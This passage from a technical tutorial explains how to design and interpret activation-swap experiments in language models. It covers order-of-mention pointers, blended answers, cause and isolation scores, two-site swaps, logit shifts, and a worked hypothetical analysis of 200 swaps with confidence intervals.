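But some pairs of prompts get a line in the graph even if the site has no effect. When both prompts ask about the same position, the position hypothesis predicts no change in either direction. With ten equally common positions, this is true of about 10% of pairs, so the 24% should be compared with 10%, not zero. It seems better to leave these pairs out of the graph than to count them as successes or failures.

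Chance is a smaller worry, because it doesn't explain a group of fifty prompts in which every pair is consistent. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were consistent at random, the largest such group would typically have seven or eight members.

Once a property looks responsible, researchers can test it by writing new pairs that vary only that property. Those results shouldn't go into the original average, because the new pairs come from a different population. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a correction for researchers who want to concentrate on failures and still report one overall rate. Some of the new pairs must come from the original population, and each result is weighted by the probability of picking that pair under the original sampling, divided by its probability under the new sampling.

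### A third agent near the predicted one

In the four-accident pair, the order pointer predicts "Ines", the third agent. The agents on either side of her are Paul, whom the event explanation predicts, and Omar, who is the answer if the swap does nothing. If the pointer is off by one place, a researcher would therefore count the result as evidence for the event explanation or conclude that the swap did nothing. Detecting near misses requires a longer story, with the other predicted agents at least two places away from the pointer's target.

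Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who saw such near misses in their lists of 20 facts, wrote a formula for how their three mechanisms combine. Let *p* be the position that the order pointer leads to, *l* the position of the fact that contains the source question's word, and *r* the position that the direct pointer leads to. The score of the answer in fact *i* is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

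N is a bell curve centred on *p*, so facts near the target also gain some score. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two mechanisms each raise a single fact. The width of the bell curve depends on the position and on the number of facts, *n*:

σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

A softmax turns the 20 scores into probabilities. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers: 20 weights for each of the two sharp mechanisms, one for the order pointer, and three for the width.

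To fit them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* in Gemma-2-2B, and averaged the probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and half of the rest for the final test. The table shows the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its fact | In the middle | Last |
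|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact order pointer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred order pointer only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact order pointer only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every fact | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scored 0.95, the exact pointer alone 0.44, and a uniform guess 0.50. The exact pointer scores below a uniform guess because it gives no probability to any other fact, and the scoring penalises this heavily when the model's own probabilities are spread out. Order still seems to matter, since allowing the pointer to blur raises its score well above that of the uniform guess, and removing the pointer from the full formula lowers the score to 0.67 or 0.68.

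The formula leaves out some interactions. For example, when the word's fact is close to the pointer's target, the word's effect grows and the pointer's shrinks. Because the formula was fitted to averaged results, the fit also can't show whether each swap spreads probability over several answers or concentrates it on one answer that misses by a different amount each time. The individual answers and logits would show this.

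The model can also answer with a third agent because it favours that agent's name when damaged. To separate the two causes, a researcher can keep the base story and change the source so that the pointer leads to the seventh accident instead of the fourth. If the pointer is blurred, the wrong answers should move to the sixth and eighth agents, whereas a favoured name should remain the most common error. The researcher can then add filler to test whether the errors fall on agents that are near in the order of facts or near in tokens.

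### An answer made from two answers

Zhou's experiment paired a base question about apple crumble with a source question about baked trout, the second dish in the source list. After a swap at layer 22 of Gemma, the model answered "pear tart", the second dish in the base list. After a swap at layer 33, it answered "baked apple crumble".

Zhou's swap changes one vector, at the last token of the prompt. That vector determines the first word of the answer. When the model chooses the word after "baked", it can again attend to the base list and question, which contain no trout. It then finishes with the base's own dish.

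This explains how two ways of scoring the same swaps can disagree so much. At layer 23, the source's first token appeared in 67.0% of Gemma's answers, and from that layer on, a first-token score suggests that the swap copies the answer. But the complete source answer appeared in at most 9.8% of cases at any layer in Gemma, 4.1% in Llama and 2.1% in Qwen. A researcher who scored only complete answers might conclude that the late layers hold nothing from the source.

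The same reasoning applies to "pear tart". The swap only needed to select "pear", and the model could then read "tart" from the base list. A complete answer from the base story is therefore not evidence that the copied vector determined more than one word.

The flood stories could lead to similar blends if the characters had full names. Suppose Nora Reed caused the flood in the base story and Vera Stone caused it in the source. If the swap produces "Vera Reed", the researcher can give the model the unaltered base story, start the answer with "Vera", and let the model continue. If the model again writes "Reed", transferring the first name alone is enough to explain the blend. If it writes something else, the swap probably affected the surname too.

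One-word names prevent blends such as "Vera Reed", which combines "Vera Stone" and "Nora Reed", but they also remove evidence about how much of the answer transferred. Another option is to also copy the source's vectors at the answer's own tokens, which tests whether the complete name is available in the source run. Blends need their own row in the results, since counting them as either original name would hide the partial transfer.

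### The agent moves and the outcome stays

Suppose Nora floods the cellar in the base story and Paul floods the attic in the source story. A researcher copies vectors at the flood sentence, before the question, so they can ask two questions about the same edited story.

| Who caused the flood? | Which room flooded? | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | The cellar | The agent only |
| Nora | The attic | The outcome only |
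| Paul | The attic | Both |
| Nora | The cellar | Neither |

Asking only the first question can't separate the first row from the third. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines scores for this situation, using facts about entities such as cities and occupations. In its example, a swap meant to change the continent replaces part of the model's activity for Paris with the matching part for Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

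- **Cause score:** the share of swaps after which the answer about the targeted attribute becomes the source's.
- **Isolation score:** the share of swaps after which an answer about another attribute stays the same, averaged over the other attributes.

Their overall score is the average of the two. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses the same two measures. It trains a mask that selects which features to move from Tokyo to Paris, aiming to change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

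The average of the cause and isolation scores can be misleading by itself. A swap with no effect scores 0% on cause and 100% on isolation, and a swap that copies everything about the source scores the reverse. Both average 50%, so the averages of 53–62% for whole-vector swaps in *MIB* are hard to interpret without the separate scores.

Separate rates for the agent and the room don't show how often both results occur in the same swap. If the agent moves in 60% of swaps and the room stays the same in 60%, both could happen together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. For stories, it is therefore worth counting the swaps in each of the four rows of the table above, not only the two totals.

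Some attributes can't stay the same when another changes. Huang and colleagues point out that a city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. In the flood story, if Paul becomes the agent of the flood, the answer to "What did Nora cause?" should change too, so that question tests whether the edited story is consistent. "Which room flooded?" tests isolation, because either person could have flooded either room. Huang and colleagues also warn that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no swap can reach 100% on both scores.

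Li and colleagues trained part of Llama-3.1-8B's vector at a city's name to carry the city's language, using a method from Huang and colleagues that rewards both cause and isolation. On new data, swap accuracy was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. Using the graph procedure, they then found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, with a swap accuracy of about 98% within each. They conclude that the trained part separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general.

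The 98% is weak evidence of transfer. When both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is "English" before and after the swap, so a swap with no effect would score just as well. These pairs show that the swap does little damage, but evidence of transfer has to come from pairs with different languages, where the swaps mostly failed. High accuracy on flood-story pairs would have the same problem if Paul were the agent in both stories.

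Asking several questions can also show how much of a story one site holds. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used texts in which three boxes hold three objects and two boxes then swap contents. Copying the vector at the full stop after the swap instruction affected the answer for one box but did not carry over the new contents of all three, which suggests that the model had not stored a complete updated list there. Copying the vector at the colon before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. This is less surprising, because the colon comes after the question, and each source run had already processed the relevant question by then.

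Even when an agent and an outcome each transfer separately, adding the two changes may not be enough to transfer both. Zhou tested this on lists in which two people each do two things, and calculated the average change in the last token's vector when the question switches to the other person, to the other action, or to both. Applying the average change for switching both gave the predicted answer in 68.5% of cases in Qwen, 57.1% in Gemma and 26.0% in Llama. Applying the sum of the two single changes gave it in 43.8%, 44.0% and 18.8%.

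Order of mention explains at least part of this gap. If the vector specifies a place in the list, changing either the person or the action moves it to another place. Adding those two moves may not lead to the place of the fact that has both the new person and the new action. A failed sum therefore doesn't show that the model lacks information about either the agent or the outcome.

### Nothing moves until two sites change together

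If a swap has no effect, it may have copied only half of a reference. Prakash and colleagues found an example when they added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to their stories about drinks. In the base story, one character can't see what the other does, so the right answer about the other's container is "unknown". In the source story, the character can see it, so the answer is the drink. They copied vectors at the visibility sentence, at the question and answer prompt, or at both.

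| Tokens copied | Layers where the swap worked |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither set of tokens worked alone, but both together did. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a reference to the visibility sentence, with one copy staying at that sentence and another moving to the later tokens. In these layers, the model matches the two copies and retrieves information about the other character. If only one copy comes from the source, the two don't match and the model retrieves nothing.

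Alternatively, the sentence and the later tokens might each hold enough information to keep the answer at "unknown", so the swap works only when it replaces both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because "unknown" is both the base answer and the likely result of a failed match. The reverse swap, where the base answer is "beer", could help. Swapping one site should change the answer to "unknown" if it breaks the match, but leave it at "beer" if the other site holds enough information on its own.

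Copying both sites is also a larger intervention, so the changed information has more ways to reach the answer. Its success is stronger evidence because copying either site alone failed in the same layers.

For a flood story, the two halves could be a mark at "flooded" in the story and a matching mark at "flood" in the question. Three swaps are enough for a first diagnosis:

| First site alone | Second site alone | Both | Likely explanation |
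|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Works | Two halves that must match, or two copies of the old information |
| Works | Fails | Works | The first site is sufficient |
| Works | Works | Fails | The two changes cancel each other |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Neither site matters, or replacing them is too weak |

The third row is the cancellation that Feng and Steinhardt saw when they exchanged the marks of both the people and the countries. Adding sites can therefore make a failed swap work or a successful one fail. The last row needs the ceiling test before anyone concludes that the model doesn't use those sites.

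### Probabilities shift and the answer stays

When a swap doesn't change the model's answer, researchers often look for a change in the logits. The size of that change means little without knowing how far ahead the right answer's logit was before the swap.

The rebinding study identified a group of attention heads that select which object to retrieve, then shifted their queries or keys from one box's mark towards another's. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting the keys at the boxes multiplied the ratio of attention on the new box's facts to attention on the old box's facts by about seven. But it raised the new object's logit relative to the old one's by only 0.04, less than a random shift did, so moving attention did little to change the answer.

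Shifting the queries instead raised the new object's relative logit by 4.25. In the unaltered model, the correct object led by 8.87 on average, so it would typically still lead by more than 4 after the edit. The study also reports a "switch" rate of 47% for this edit. This is the share of examples in which the heads' main target changed, though a reader could easily mistake it for the share of changed answers.

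The other models show why raw shifts are hard to compare. The table gives the largest average shift among the edits to queries or keys.

| Model | Average lead of the right object | Largest shift | Shift from a random direction | Largest shift ÷ lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.87 | 4.35 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.83 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
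| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.72 | 2.92 | 1.02 | 0.62 |

A shift of about 1 exceeds the average lead in the smallest Llama model but would hardly matter in Gemma-3-12B. The ratio of the shift to the average lead is only a guide, because Llama-3.2-3B answers just 71% of the examples correctly and its small average lead combines correct answers with wrong ones. Measuring how often the edit changes the model's answer requires counting the changed answers.

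A candidate's logit can also change because the logits of all the candidates change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which objects are put into boxes, moved and taken out. They compared an object's logit in CodeLlama-13B with and without a sentence that removed it from a box. Most objects' logits rose when the sentence was present, including those of some removed objects. When the question was about the box from which the object had been removed, that object's logit hardly changed on average, but it fell relative to the others. The removed object's logit alone would therefore not show the sentence's effect.

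The opposite mistake is just as easy in a flood story. If a swap raises "Paul", "Ines" and "Omar" by 3 each, its effect isn't specific to Paul. The comparison should therefore include every person in the story. If "Paul" does rise more than the others, asking about another accident after the same edit, as described earlier, can show whether the advantage is tied to the flood or just to his name.

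Asiaee puts logit shifts on the usual scale, from 0 for the base run to 1 for the source run, and clips values outside that range to 0 or 1. Some of the paper's confidence intervals require this clipping, but it can create an effect from noise. If half of the swaps score 0.2 and the other half −0.2, the true average is 0, but clipping raises it to 0.1. It is safer to report the unclipped values too, and to clip the control in the same way.

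Tang and colleagues also show how to follow up a shift that leaves the answer unchanged. The relative drop appeared even when the object was removed from a different box than the one in the question. They suspected that the model marks an object as removed everywhere, which gives the right answer in ordinary texts, where each object is in only one box. So they wrote 300 texts where this would give the wrong answer. In one, a hat is placed in Box 3, the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out in 84% of them, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

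They also found that a classifier could detect the removal from the vectors at both the object and the box number. Erasing this information at the object often brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number didn't. For a swap that shifts the score for "Paul" without changing the answer, the equivalent step is to write a story in which the two agents have almost equal scores before the swap. If the shift is real and specific, it should change the answer to this story more often than a control of the same size does.

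### An invented set of 200 swaps

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a researcher swaps the last token's vector between stories with eight accidents and eight agents. Each story asks who caused one accident, and the researcher hypothesizes that the vector holds this agent. The researcher arranges the pairs so that the order pointer, the event, the source's answer and "no effect" each predict a different name, and none of the other three names is next to the pointer's target. Across the pairs, the pointer leads to each of the eight places 25 times.

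| Answer after the swap | Pointer leads to first or last place | Pointer leads to a middle place | All swaps | Control: same question in another story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent at the pointer's target | 44 | 48 | 92 | 3 |
| A neighbour of that agent | 2 | 42 | 44 | 5 |
| The source's answer | 2 | 33 | 35 | 4 |
| The agent of the event in the source question | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The base's own answer | 2 | 18 | 20 | 182 |
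| Another agent | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 | 200 |

The agent hypothesis predicts the source's answer, so its swap accuracy is 35 ÷ 200 = 17.5%. That figure alone doesn't show that the site weakly represents the agent. The order pointer's accuracy is higher, at 92 ÷ 200 = 46%, but that 46% combines two very different results.

A simple confidence interval makes it possible to compare them. Asiaee gives a bound that holds for any score between 0 and 1:

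margin of error = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here *n* is the number of swaps and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 200 swaps, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. The margin is 19 points for the 50 swaps to the first or last place and 11 points for the 150 swaps to a middle place.

The pointer's rate is 44 ÷ 50 = 88% at the ends (interval 69% to 100%) and 48 ÷ 150 = 32% in the middle (interval 21% to 43%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the researcher planned this split before seeing the results.

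Confusion between neighbouring agents may explain why the middle is worse. Each middle target has two neighbours, and each of these stories also has two agents whom no explanation predicts. If the errors were unrelated to position, the two groups would be chosen about equally often, but neighbours were chosen 42 times and the unpredicted agents 6 times. The pointer therefore seems to lead to roughly the right place, although ruling out token distance would require adding filler.

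The 35 source answers also need an explanation, since the control produced those names only 4 times. The general bound is too wide to separate the two rates, but the exact binomial interval, which Asiaee allows for results that are simply right or wrong, gives roughly 12–24% for the main swap and 1–5% for the control. Something connected with the source's answer therefore has an effect, mostly where the pointer is blurred. It could be the agent, the answer word or a direct pointer to the name.

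To separate the direct pointer from the other two, the researcher runs 60 new swaps with the pointer in the middle and gives the source's agent a name missing from the base story. At the earlier rate of 22% for middle places, a stored agent or word should produce this name about 13 times. Suppose the name appears once at the original layer and 54 times at the next layer. As in the missing-answer test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, this pattern suggests a direct pointer at the original layer.

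We can conclude that, in stories from this template, the vector at the original layer mainly specifies a position in the order of mention, precisely for the first and last positions and loosely for those in the middle. A direct pointer also contributes. The 17.5% figure is not evidence of an agent variable. At the next layer, the vector holds either the agent or the answer word, and the next test would be to ask about the agent's home town to distinguish the two.

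These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance and that the swaps are independent. Reusing the same names in many pairs, or checking the results every few swaps and stopping when they look good, would make the true uncertainty larger. Asiaee gives a version of the bound that stays valid under such checking, but its margin at 200 swaps is about 19 points, twice the margin of these intervals.
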